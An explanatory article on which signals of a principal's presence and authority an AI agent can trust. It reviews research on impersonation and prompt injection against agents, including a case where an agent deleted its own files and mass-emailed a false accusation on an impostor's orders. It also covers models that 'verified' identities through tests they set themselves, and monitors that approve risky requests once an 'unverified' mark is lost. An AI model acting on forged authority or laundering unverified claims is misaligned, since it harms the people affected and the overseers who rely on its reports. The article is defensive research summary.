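# Which signals of an authorised person's presence an AI agent should trust before it acts

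## What an agent must establish before it acts for someone

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks such as sending messages, changing records, unlocking doors or making payments. The person it acts for is its principal. Computer systems have usually identified their user at the start. Someone types a password, and the system treats whatever follows as that person's doing. This works badly for an agent, which may listen to a room with several people in it, read messages from strangers while it works, and carry on after its principal has left.

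Suppose a smart speaker with a screen stands in the kitchen of a shared flat. Its assistant can pay from the bank account of Ruth, who set it up. At four in the afternoon, when Ruth is only sometimes home, a voice asks it to send 400 pounds to Daniel. Household assistants can already spend money in similar ways. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) describes an Auto-Buy function that purchases a product once it reaches a target price, and a screen on which customers buy by voice or touch. Several people may also share one assistant. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of how assistants built for one person affect several, gives the example of household members controlling the same appliances through one assistant. Yet most home assistants are still built on the implicit assumption of a single primary user, according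 to *Homebot* (2026), which describes an experimental home agent.

### Five questions

Whether the assistant should pay depends on five questions:

- Is anyone there?
- Is it the principal?
- Are they paying attention?
- Did they ask for this?
- May they permit it?

Presence means that the principal is at the device or in the conversation now, and able to respond. Authorisation means permission for a particular action, and presence alone does not give it. The five questions need separate answers because any two of them can have different answers.

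| True | False | In the flat |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is there | It is Ruth | The lodger is cooking and Ruth is at work. |
| Someone is there | They are paying attention | Ruth has fallen asleep beside the speaker. |
| Ruth asked for this | Someone is there | Last night Ruth ordered a payment for noon today, and at noon the flat is empty. |
| Ruth may permit it | Someone is there | Ruth keeps her authority over the account while she is on a train. |
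| It is Ruth | She is paying attention | Ruth says "yes, fine" to a friend on the phone just as the assistant waits for an answer. |
| It is Ruth | She asked for this | The instruction to pay stood in an email that the assistant was reading to her. |
| It is Ruth | She may permit it | The money is in a joint account, and payments need her brother's consent too. |
| Ruth is paying attention | She asked for this | Ruth listens to a bill and says nothing about paying it. |
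| Ruth may permit it | She is paying attention | Ruth taps "confirm" without reading the payee's name. |
| The speaker asked for this | The speaker may permit it | The lodger clearly wants the payment made, and the account is not his. |

If Ruth is speaking live, someone is present. Anyone paying attention to the assistant must also be present in some form, even if only on a call.

Technical standards already separate some of these questions. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the web standard behind passkeys (sign-in keys held on a phone, computer or security key), counts a touch on the device as a test of user presence. The test gives a yes-or-no result and doesn't identify the person. Verification with a PIN or fingerprint is meant to distinguish one user from another, though the W3C warns that one "user" may be several people who know the same PIN or have each enrolled a finger. For consent,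 the person must also read and understand the prompt, and agree to it. A tap on Ruth's kitchen screen therefore shows that somebody tapped it, and a correct PIN shows that the person entering it knew it, but neither shows that anyone read Daniel's name.

A person can be present without having requested an action, which is an old problem in web security. NIST's *Glossary*, from the digital-identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a bank customer who clicks a malicious link in an email while another browser window is still connected to the bank, which triggers a large transfer. The real customer is signed in and at the keyboard, but did not mean to make the transfer. Voice assistants can similarly mistake overheard talk for a request. In *MSI-Bench*, Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2026) cut synthesised group conversations short at a point where people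 were still talking to one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded anyway in 21.5% of the English cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 48.2%. An unwanted reply is much less serious than an unwanted payment, but an agent with a payment tool could make such a payment through the same mistake.

An agent that knows who is speaking can still misjudge who has the authority to decide. In another part of the benchmark, one person asks for something that a second person controls. If the second person has approved the request, the agent should do exactly what they approved. If they have rejected it, the agent should refuse, and if they haven't decided, it should check with them. The best system passed 86.5% of these cases in English. Where the person in charge never took a position, open-weight models went ahead in 28.6% of cases. Xiong and colleagues then replaced the audio with a transcript that labelled each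 speaker, so the models didn't have to work out who had said what, but the figure was no better, at 33.3%.

### Signals, claims and credentials

An agent has to answer the five questions from signals. A signal is any observation used as evidence of presence, identity or permission, such as a voice, a movement in the hall or a typed PIN. A claim is a statement of identity or permission that nothing outside the text supports. "This is Ruth" is a claim, even when Ruth says it. A credential is evidence of identity that a system outside the model can check, such as a digital signature made with a key on Ruth's phone. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) illustrates the difference with an agent on the chat service Discord. The agent caught an impostor using its owner's display name when it checked the account's user ID, but it accepted the same name in a new private channel.

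A recognised voice is stronger evidence of identity than a person's own claim, but weaker than a credential. *Homebot* uses optional speaker verification to produce a "lightweight member signal", an identifier that is sent with the spoken request and helps the agent tell one household member's context from another's. This signal is good enough for choosing the right shopping list but a poor basis for a payment, because it is only the output of a voice recogniser and the member's bank cannot check it.

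Some systems have less than that, because the agent itself states who made the request and the tool accepts this without checking. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four tool-using voice agents on simulated groups of people with different permissions. The agents made at least one unauthorised or misattributed tool call in 21.81% to 71.81% of episodes, depending on the agent. In one restaurant scene, Gemini 3.8 Live mistook a guest called Cameron, who had no access to the booking system, for another guest called Avery, and twice called the booking tool under Avery's identity. Cameron got his answer, so the result alone would not have revealed the error. When Lin and colleagues stopped counting sessions with such calls as successes, the agents' success rates fell by 11 to 24 percentage points. The voices were synthetic and the scenes deliberately difficult, so these rates should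 not be taken as rates for real settings, but the tools' failure to check who is asking does not depend on the simulation.

Binding ties a signal to one person, one request and one moment. A genuine signal with weak binding can mislead badly. *SoK*, a 2021 review of household sensors by He, Zhao and colleagues, mentions an informal test in which Google Home seemed to verify only the person who spoke the wake phrase, and then accepted commands from someone else. The first voice was genuine but had no tie to the command. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, a 2026 proof of concept, argues that the specific request must satisfy the policy in force, even when the agent's identity is known or someone has delegated a credential to it. It proposes a cryptographic proof that covers the agent, the request, the circumstances and the policy together. In the flat, an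 approval from Ruth's phone that names Daniel, the 400 pounds and this afternoon's request has strong binding, while a note in the assistant's memory that "Ruth approved" has hardly any.

Freshness is how recently a signal was produced. It needs its own check because a valid signature looks the same a year later, and NIST points out that digital signatures alone give no protection against replay. The usual remedy is a challenge, in which the checking system sends a value it has never used before and accepts only a response computed from that value. A signal can also become outdated during a long session. If Ruth unlocked the screen at noon and the assistant hears the voice at four, the assistant may need what NIST calls reauthentication, which confirms the person's continued presence and intent.

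### False accepts and false rejects

A false accept happens when the assistant takes the wrong person, or nobody at all, for the principal, and a false reject happens when it fails to recognise the principal who is there. A false accept can cost Ruth 400 pounds, which she may not get back. A false reject usually takes her half a minute, while she finds her phone and approves the payment on it. It does more harm if Daniel is her landlord and the rent is due. If it happens every day, she may well switch the check off, which leaves her less protected than a more lenient check would have. The ratio between the harms of the two errors determines how sure the assistant must be before it pays.

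Both terms concern who is present. If the assistant correctly recognises Ruth but then pays on an instruction she never gave, the payment is unauthorised even though the identity check made no error. A low false-accept rate therefore does not mean that an agent rarely acts without permission.

Manufacturers already vary their checks with the stakes. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* explains that a guest who asks a shared speaker for music gets it from the account of the first person who set up voice recognition. A mistake there does little harm. For personal results, Google treats an unmatched voice as a guest, according to an older help text, but warns that someone whose voice is similar to the owner's might get through and, for instance, send an email. When Google piloted voice confirmation of purchases in 2020, TechSpot reported a warning on the set-up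 page that a similar voice or a recording might confirm a purchase. Google capped the amount per purchase and the number of purchases per day. Such caps limit the loss from each false accept but don't make one less likely.

A check can also cover less than its name suggests. Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* explains how to restrict voice orders to recognised household members, but says the restriction doesn't apply to digital purchases, such as Kindle books, or to Amazon Pay transactions.

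An attacker can cause a false accept in three standard ways. Spoofing produces a false signal that a check accepts as real, such as an imitation of Ruth's voice. Replay presents a recording of a genuine signal, such as Ruth's own words from yesterday. Relay passes on a live signal from a distance so that its source seems near, as when Ruth talks on a call and a loudspeaker in the kitchen plays her voice. A liveness check, which tests whether a face, voice or fingerprint comes from a living person now, is meant to catch recordings and copies. It may do little against relay, because the voice on the call is live and is Ruth's own.

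Missing signals can mislead too. He and colleagues distinguish a camera with a clear view of an empty room from one whose lens is covered with paper. Neither detects a person, but only the clear view is evidence that nobody is there. So an assistant can't conclude that Ruth is out just because it has no sign of her.

### Four sources of error

The lodger is the most ordinary threat in the example. The threat model in He et al. centres on children, flatmates, guests and domestic workers, who need no technical skill and often have a stronger motive than a stranger. When the lodger is in the kitchen, a motion sensor correctly detects someone but can't show whether it is Ruth. He can record her voice over several weeks or pick up her phone while she sleeps. He may also overhear the four-digit code that Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* describes for confirming orders aloud.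 The assistant therefore needs evidence that he cannot borrow, copy or overhear.

Unlike the lodger, a remote attacker has to fake a presence in the flat or find a way around the need for one, though he may be a skilled programmer. A button on the speaker would stop him if someone had to press it by hand and his software could not imitate the press, but it would not delay the lodger at all. The strength of a signal therefore depends on who might have produced it. The two kinds of attacker also overlap, since a neighbour outside the flat can talk to a voice assistant through an open window.

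A third party doesn't need to imitate Ruth to direct the assistant. He can put an instruction in an invoice, web page or message that it reads. Ruth can be standing at the counter, correctly recognised and listening, while the assistant follows a sentence from her inbox. Stronger authentication does not help much here. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) likewise notes that the credentials of running software prove that a trusted process is connected but do not guarantee what it will do next, and that an attacker can inject new instructions without changing the underlying model. The assistant must therefore keep track of where each instruction came from, and must not treat words in an email as words from Ruth.

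An agent can make mistakes even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Ruth's sister may sound like her, a cat can set off an occupancy sensor, and Ruth may know two people called Daniel. Crowded rooms seem to make mistakes more likely, though the evidence is mixed. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, tool-using agents' rate of fully successful sessions was roughly 20% to 29% lower with groups of four to seven people than with groups of two or three. Xiong and colleagues found no significant difference between two speakers and three. Their scenes were short and scripted, and one extra voice is a small change, so both results can be right. Reading the payee and amount back before payment helps with many of these mistakes, provided Ruth is the one who hears it and she is listening.

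### From signals to a decision

The assistant should first assess each signal by asking which of the five questions it helps answer, what ties it to Ruth and to this payment, how recent it is, and who else could have produced it. A voice that resembles Ruth's is decent evidence that someone is in the kitchen and weaker evidence that the speaker is Ruth. The voice conveys a request, but it doesn't show that Ruth is allowed to spend from the account. The assistant has to establish that from the bank's records or from the way she set up the device.

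Next the assistant combines the signals, one question at a time. Footsteps, a kitchen light and a running tap are all evidence that someone is home, but even together they are not evidence that Ruth agreed to pay Daniel. Her voice and her phone seem to be separate evidence that she is there, but a lodger could supply both by playing a recording of her and holding her phone.

The assistant chooses whether to act, ask, wait or refuse only after answering these questions, and the action determines which answers it needs. Playing music may require only that somebody is in the room. A payment that Ruth arranged beforehand may need nobody in the room if she left a mandate, which is a signed, limited permission that an agent may use later. A payment of 400 pounds on a spoken request needs good evidence that Ruth is asking, that she has the details right and that the account is hers to use. With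 that evidence, the assistant can act. If something is missing that Ruth could supply, it should ask her. If it cannot reach her and the payment can be delayed, it should wait. It should refuse if she has already said no, or if the person asking has no authority over the account and the person who does will not agree. If its only evidence is a familiar-sounding voice at four in the afternoon, the assistant should send Daniel's name and the amount to Ruth's phone and leave the money in the account until she answers.

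## Messages that claim to come from the principal

The assistant in Ruth's kitchen has sent Daniel's name and the amount to her phone. A minute later, a chat message arrives under the name Ruth: "Yes, go ahead, it's me." Whether the assistant should act on it depends on what evidence there is, besides the name, that Ruth sent it. A message can carry several kinds of evidence, which differ mainly in who else could have produced them.

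| What arrives | Who else could supply it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The display name "Ruth" | Anyone who can edit a profile | Someone chose that name |
| Ruth's tone and turns of phrase | Anyone who has read her messages, or a language model that imitates them | Someone writes like Ruth |
| A fact that only Ruth should know | Her family, the lodger, anyone who has seen her post | The sender has come across the fact |
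| The account identifier that the chat service attaches | Anyone signed in to her account | The message came through her account |
| A valid signature over the message | Any person or program able to use her key | Her key signed exactly these words |

The name, the tone and the private fact are only claims. The account identifier and the signature can serve as credentials only if the assistant's software gets them from the chat service or checks them itself. If the sender types Ruth's account number into the message, the number is still a claim, even if it is correct.

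### Why a language model judges senders badly

A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's messages, its stored memories and the documents it reads as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments). Markers in the sequence show where each part came from. A sentence such as "the account holder has approved this" in a document is just more tokens chosen by whoever wrote the document. Leong (2026) points out in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* that an attacker controls those words but not the role labels that the host system assigns or any check that runs outside the model.

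The labels do not reliably determine whom the model treats as the speaker. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined several models' internal representations when a text's style and label disagreed, for example when text that read like a user's message was labelled as a tool's output. The perceived role followed the style, and relabelling had even less effect on text in the assistant's own style. The model may therefore give a sentence in an invoice some of Ruth's authority if it sounds like her, even though it is labelled as part of a document.

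Models do retain some information about the source of a text. Leong trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four open-weight models, and the classifiers identified a text's marked source with 97.5% to 100% accuracy. Without the markers, accuracy fell to chance. The experiments do not show that the models use this information when they choose a tool call.

Leong put a forged deletion order with an official-looking header into an agent's memory, beside a record with an instruction to keep its files. The test only simulated the deletion. Under a system prompt that did not forbid deleting, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each called the deletion tool in all 150 trials. Without the forged authority, the rates were 0%, 36% and 62%. These results came from one effective wording. Across 50 wordings and 29 model endpoints, the average rate was 1.21% under the scoring rule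 fixed before the data came in, and 12.9% under a broader rule chosen afterwards. An earlier version of the paper gave only the lower figure, and Leong now warns readers not to cite it for its main results.

In a further test, all ten endpoints carried out a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority. A filter that looks for false titles would have missed this request.

### Display names and account identifiers

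In the two-week study *Agents of Chaos*, a participant repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash, which ran on the language model Kimi K2.5, refused and referred the requests to its owner, a researcher named Chris. The participant then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same Discord channel. Discord user IDs stay the same when a display name changes, so Ash noticed that the ID was not Chris's and refused again.

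In a new private channel, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had formed there. It inferred from the display name and the tone of the messages that it was talking to its owner, and checked nothing further. The impostor had needed only to edit a profile, not to steal a password. Ash began preparing a system shutdown and, on the impostor's instructions, deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character description and records of dealings with people. The impostor also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access.

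The user ID had protected Ash only where Ash had something to compare it with, because an agent can't recognise its principal by ID without a trusted record of that ID. *Agents of Chaos* suggests writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's system instructions, so that it is available in every channel. This works on Discord but is harder to apply to an agent that also receives email, texts and calls, where a stable identifier may not exist. It also relies on the model to compare the IDs, which ordinary code could do instead before the message reaches the model.

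After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same trick to pose as Chris and report an invented emergency about a named person. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list, and within minutes participants were asking about it. Ash also tried to post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but couldn't because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. Nobody could recall the emails, unlike deleted files, which Chris could have restored from a backup.

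These cases show that the failure can happen but give little indication of how often. Several researchers tried and failed to pose as the owner before one of them found the gap between channels. One agent also refused more than fourteen variations on messages with fake authority tags, replying that such tags confer no authority. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a paper about an authorisation gateway for agents, rebuilt the identity-hijack case and ran it on six models, only one of which attempted the dangerous call. But an attacker can keep trying, and Ash's earlier refusals did not protect it in a channel where it had no record of them.

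An account identifier doesn't show who is sending messages if someone else has taken over the account. One researcher posed as Andy, the owner of two agents called Doug and Mira, and emailed them that a thief now controlled Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, correctly refused to believe the email. But they checked by messaging Andy on Discord, where he replied that it was still him. A thief in control of the account would have sent the same reply. The agents also treated each other's agreement as support, although both relied on the same Discord account.

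The sender then offered a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug rejected both because the sender controlled them. His reasoning was sound, but it would also have shut out a real owner who had lost his accounts. A principal therefore needs to register a second contact method, independent of the first, before anything goes wrong. If someone writes that a thief has Ruth's phone, the assistant can't check this by messaging that phone, because the thief could be the one who replies.

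### Tests that a model sets and marks itself

Asking for something only the principal would know seems a better check than a name, but it requires already having the right answer. A bank has that answer, so it can use this check to a limited extent. A language model often has nothing to compare the reply with, and may run the test anyway.

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) tested how ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 respond to a user who claims to be one of the model's developers. All five models rejected the bare claim. The user then asked each model to write questions that would distinguish a developer from an ordinary user, and to judge the answers. Abbas and Xu prepared the answers from documented facts about the model family and detailed engineering explanations. They supplied no employee record, signature or signed-in company account.

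| Model | Response to the request for a test | Verdict on identity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused to set one | Could not verify |
| ChatGPT | Set questions about technical knowledge | Could not verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Set and marked a developer test | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Set and marked a developer test | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Set and marked a developer test | Accepted the claimed identity |

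Qwen and Mistral asked the user about topics such as training data, internal evaluations and how teams were organised, but neither had a reference to check the replies against. Mistral judged the replies consistent with what a developer would know. Qwen welcomed the user back and offered help with the codebase. Each model wrote the questions, decided what a convincing answer would look like and then accepted the user's claim. Harder questions would not have helped, because nothing tied a correct answer to a particular person. ChatGPT avoided this error by treating the answers only as evidence of what the user knew.

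Abbas and Xu then asked Qwen and Mistral whether the new status changed what the user could see or do. According to both models' answers, access, safety limits and tool permissions stayed the same. The conversation with Llama was longer. After accepting the user as its developer, Llama gave supposed details of the computer it was running on, some of which contradicted the actual set-up, but it still refused to give out host names or access keys.

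The study is very small, with one outcome for each of five models and no rates over repeated runs. The models gave different answers because they were asked different questions, and Llama's conversation followed a different course. No model used a tool while acting on its false verdict, and the finding that privileges stayed the same rests on the models' replies in conversation. The study still shows that a model can correctly say it cannot check an identity and, a few turns later, claim to have checked it.

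A wrong judgment about a user's identity does more harm once other software relies on it. If the assistant writes "user verified as Ruth" into its memory, a later session may treat this as an established fact, since the entry doesn't show that the assistant was its only source.

### How the word "unverified" gets lost

Even a careful first verdict may not reach the component that needs it. In many agents, one model proposes an action, another summarises the conversation, a memory module stores a shortened version, and a monitor approves or refuses the action based on what reaches it. The first model may record that somebody claims to have permission and that no one has checked. By the time the monitor reads the note, it may state only that the person has permission. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, calls this verification-status laundering, which can happen without an attacker or an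 inserted instruction.

Hu wrote 40 requests that would be legitimate with confirmed permission and risky without it, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. The monitor saw each request under four conditions:

- no claim of permission
- a claim marked as unverified and attributed to the planning agent
- the bare statement that the action is authorised
- the same statement marked as verified

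Eleven models served as monitors. Nine were open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, were hosted. The table gives approval rates for seven of the eleven. For open-weight models, the rate is the average probability the model assigned to approval.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked "unverified" | Mark removed | Marked "verified" |
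|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hu's main measure, the status-loss effect, is the approval rate with the mark removed minus the rate with the mark in place. For Qwen2.5-14B, this is 97.5 − 8.9 = 88.6 percentage points. Removing the mark also removed the words that attributed the claim to the planner, so the figure reflects both changes. A second measure, the verification gap, is the approval rate for a verified claim minus the rate for a bare one. For the same model, the gap is 0.3 points, so the monitor gave approval almost as often when the claim of authorisation was unsupported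 as when it was verified.

Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, approved 4% of requests that came without any claim and 99.4% of those that came with a claim explicitly marked as unverified. Losing the mark hardly matters for such a monitor, because it treats even a marked claim as permission. The mark also made the monitors that did respond to it less likely to approve requests in general. Llama's approval of routine, safe requests fell from 70% to 40%.

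Most of these models are small, and all nine open-weight ones date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. But newer models can also be susceptible. The largest shift, 92.5 points, occurred in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most recent model in the test.

Hu measured how often the warning disappears in ordinary work by having two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, label summaries and memory notes without knowing which model had written them. Of 60 summaries, 10% to 13% presented the permission as a fact, and the smallest summariser caused most of these losses. Losses were much more common in memory notes, ranging from 36% for Mistral-7B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B across the five models that compressed notes for storage. Llama had lost none of the 12 warnings in its summaries, so a model that handles one step well may fail at another.

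Hu then ran the whole chain, with a small Qwen model as summariser, a larger one as memory compressor, and three different monitors. The monitors approved 0% to 5% of the risky requests when the mark was intact, and 57% to 81% after the chain. They also stopped rejecting safe requests, 47% to 100% of which they had refused before. The chain had removed the monitors' reason for caution without making them better at telling risky requests from safe ones.

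A better summariser solved only part of the problem. When Hu replaced the small Qwen model with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of outputs that kept wording about the status rose from 59% to 98%, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. The summaries tended to put the permission first and the caveat last, roughly as "authorised and within policy; verification not available". Adding an "unverified" tag to the end of notes that had lost theirs reduced approval by 15 to 27 percentage points, but approval remained far above the original level.

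Telling the monitor to accept only verified permission works for some models but not others. Hu tested this on six open-weight monitors, with an instruction to refuse or escalate anything that someone had merely claimed or reported. The instruction removed the status-loss effect in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models but increased it in the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Llama became so cautious that it approved far fewer safe requests, even when they carried verified permission. An operator could test the instruction on their model and keep it if it works, but would have to repeat the test after every change of model. The instruction also can't restore a warning that an earlier step has deleted.

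Wording also matters. Qwen2.5-14B approved 16% of the risky requests when the wording was "unverified" and 87% when it was "requester-reported". An explicit warning reduced approval to zero in all three monitors Hu tried it on. But a warning in prose passes through the same summaries and memories as any other sentence, so it could be lost or reworded along the way.

### Carrying identity and permission outside the text

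A sender's identity and permissions should be sent as structured data that no language model can write or change. Hu and Abbas and Xu base this rule on different failures. In the first, a model drops the warning that a claim is unsupported, and in the second, a model creates the support itself. Neither failure causes harm if the tool takes its information about the sender only from the structured data.

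Abbas and Xu propose four fields for such a record: the role, the system that issued it, the level of assurance and the expiry time. For Ruth, the record might show that the bank's app confirmed her as the account holder at 16:04 and that the confirmation is valid for five minutes. The model can read the record so that it can discuss it sensibly, but only the bank's app can create or renew it. The payment tool reads the record directly.

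A structured format does not reliably preserve a message's "unverified" status if a model still has to copy it. Hu passed the status through one summary, both as ordinary prose and as a field in JSON, a common format for structured data. Llama-3.1-8B kept the status in all of its prose summaries but only 10% of its JSON ones. Qwen2.5-7B did better with JSON, keeping the status in 85% to 88% of summaries, compared with 20% to 25% for prose. Because of these failures, Hu recommends a separate channel for the status, but did not build one.

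Leong built a check outside the model and tested it in 1,350 sandbox trials. It rejected all 750 records that Leong had forged, altered, replayed or left unsigned, before any model saw them. In the remaining trials, models or attackers attempted 83 deletions outside the area that the access token covered, and none removed a file. The trials tested whether fixed rules work as written, and Leong does not present them as a measure of resistance to a determined attacker. The check also could not judge whether a deletion was wanted. When an intermediary with a valid token asked for deletions inside the permitted area, the deletions went through in 31 of 42 trials.

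### aiAuthZ step by step

Kodathala's aiAuthZ applies the rule to individual chat messages. It is a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and allows or denies each call. It runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no password or key. Each person who joins receives a role, such as owner, member or guest, and a secret key that the gateway also holds. Suppose Ruth, an owner, sends the message "Pay Daniel 400 pounds".

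1. **Signature.** Software on her side computes a short code from the message and her secret key:

   code = HMAC-SHA256(key; user, session, SHA-256(message), nonce, time)

SHA-256 turns the message into a fixed-length fingerprint, and HMAC mixes the key into the result to produce a code. Changing one word of the message or one digit of the time changes the code, and nobody can compute the right code without the key.

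2. **Time window.** The gateway compares the time in the message with its own clock. By default it rejects anything outside a window of 300 seconds. It then recomputes the code with its copy of Ruth's key and checks that the two match.

3. **Nonce.** The nonce is a random value for a single use. The gateway records each one and rejects a message whose nonce it has already seen. The time window stops old recordings of a message, and the nonce stops a copy that arrives within the five minutes.

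4. **Link to the latest message.** The first verified message ties the session to Ruth, and the gateway rejects messages from any other user in that session. Each further verified message becomes the active one for a limited time. The agent must quote the active message's identifier with every tool call, so a call can succeed only for a while after a verified message.

5. **Policy.** The gateway looks up what Ruth's role allows. It checks whether an owner may use the tool, whether the details of the call stay within the limits, such as permitted recipients, web addresses and file paths, and whether there have been too many calls. A tool that the policy does not mention is forbidden by default. The agent can neither read nor change these rules.

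The gateway then returns its decision before anything happens and adds it to a log. Each log entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so later edits can be detected. With this system, the impostor's display name would not have helped, because their messages would have carried either the impostor's own role or no valid signature.

Kodathala gave 15 models eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos* and ran each scenario five times. A model failed a scenario if it made the dangerous call even once. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three, and Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the set, refused four. The gateway blocked every dangerous call, whichever model made it, and took at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide. As Kodathala acknowledges, this is unsurprising, because the policy barred non-owners from using exactly the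 tools that the scenarios required. The result is still useful because the protection no longer depends on the model.

Kodathala compared his full gateway with two reduced versions on nine scenarios to isolate what the signatures contribute. The full gateway blocked all nine. The version that checked only the details of each call blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the owner also needs, so a rule about the tool had to allow both people or neither. The version with tokens that delegate authority but no limits on the details of a call blocked none. Kodathala wrote both reduced versions himself, in the style of two competing systems, so the scores describe the parts of his design rather than the competitors' products.

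### What a valid signature leaves open

The evidence for aiAuthZ comes from one author testing his own system, mostly against attacks it was designed to stop. He has released the code, but he did not compare aiAuthZ on a shared benchmark with defences that run inside the agent, or let an agent carry out the destructive actions on a real, unprotected machine.

The gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. In tests with two agent programs that still had their own file, shell and web tools switched on, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. Kodathala offers a program that detects when an agent's own tools overlap with the gateway's, and a network set-up in which the gateway is the agent's only way out. The strongest remedy is to keep passwords and access keys on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it has no credentials to log in with. All of these depend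 on the person who installs the system.

Because the gateway also holds a copy of the shared key, it could produce Ruth's signature itself. The operator may accept the log as evidence that Ruth sent a message, but the log would not settle a dispute between Ruth and the operator. Signatures made with a private key that only Ruth holds would settle it, but they would be slower to check and the keys would take more work to manage.

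A signature also shows possession of a key, not the presence of a living person. If the lodger picks up Ruth's unlocked phone and her chat app signs everything he types, his messages are as valid as hers. A program with access to the key can sign while she is asleep. For the message "Yes, go ahead, it's me", a valid signature would rule out a stranger with an edited profile, but not the lodger, unless the phone required a further check before using the key, as passkeys and device sign-in can.

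The assistant may act on someone else's words even when Ruth is holding the phone. Suppose she signs the message "Read me today's post", and an invoice in the post contains an instruction to pay 400 pounds. If the assistant follows it, the payment call carries the identifier of Ruth's latest message. The gateway checks that an owner is using a tool that owners may use, but it does not compare the call with what Ruth asked for. Kodathala says that only the policy limits an injected instruction that acts under the user's authority. Leong's intermediary with the valid token got its deletions in much the same way.

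The policy's effectiveness here depends on how narrow it is. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks through text that an agent reads, the gateway blocked all seven calls that two models made on an attacker's behalf. It blocked them because the payees were not on a list of known payees. Signatures played no part, because the injected text and the real user shared one identity. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new, and the share of ordinary tasks that the models completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80%. The attacks would have failed without the gateway too, since neither model had completed one when it had no defence.

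If Ruth has never paid Daniel before, such a list would stop the payment even when she wants it. A wider policy would let it through, but would also allow a payment prompted by instructions in an invoice. The assistant can avoid this choice by asking Ruth to sign the specific payee and amount, and by having the payment tool reject any call that differs from what she signed.

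## Sign-ins, unlocked devices and deliberate gestures

If Ruth's phone signs a payment of 400 pounds to Daniel, the bank learns that her key signed it. Whether Ruth was holding the phone depends on what the phone asked for before it used the key. A fingerprint taken a second earlier is good evidence that she was there, but an app that has stayed signed in since Monday is hardly evidence at all. The usual signals from devices and accounts, from weakest to strongest, are:

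1. A live session token, such as the cookie that keeps a browser signed in, shows that someone signed in earlier and that the software now connecting has the token.
2. An unlocked screen shows that someone unlocked the device and that it hasn't locked since.
3. Recent keyboard or mouse activity shows that someone is using the device now, provided that no program is producing the input.
4. A tap on a security key shows that somebody touched the key just now.
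5. A PIN or biometric check on the device shows that the person there knows the PIN or has an enrolled face or finger.
6. A signature over the exact action, made after such a check, shows that someone who passed the check released the key for this payee and this amount.

The order holds for a computer that only people operate, but keyboard and mouse activity ranks last when an agent operates the computer. The signature would be weaker evidence of Ruth's presence than a tap if the check didn't come before it.

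### How a passkey answers a challenge

Taps, PIN checks and signatures often come from the same mechanism, the passkey. When Ruth registers a passkey with her bank, her phone creates a pair of keys. The bank stores the public key, and the private key stays with the authenticator, W3C's term for the device or program that signs for her.

1. The bank's server generates a random value, the challenge, and sends it to Ruth's browser.
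2. The browser puts the challenge and the web address that requested it into a record called the client data. It then computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the record.
3. The authenticator checks that the key belongs to the bank's domain, so a lookalike site can't get a signature from it.
4. The authenticator asks Ruth for a gesture, such as a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint.
5. The authenticator assembles its own data, which include a hash of the bank's domain, a byte of yes-or-no flags and a counter. It signs these data together with the browser's hash:

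   signature = Sign(private key; authenticator data ‖ hash(client data))

   The sign ‖ means that one item follows the other.

6. The bank checks the signature with the public key and compares the challenge, the web address, the domain and the flags with the values it expected.

The fresh challenge rules out replay, and a response made for one site fails at another because the signature covers the web address.

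The counter helps to detect a copied key. An authenticator that supports it raises the number with every signature, so a number that hasn't risen may mean that two copies of the key are in use. It may also mean that there was a fault or that responses arrived out of order. The mismatch doesn't show whether the original or the copy made the latest signature. Some authenticators always send zero.

### What the two flags mean

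The authenticator sets the "user present" flag after a presence test, which is usually a touch. It sets the "user verified" flag after a PIN, password or biometric check. A touch alone therefore gives the bank only the "user present" flag, even if Ruth was the one who touched the authenticator.

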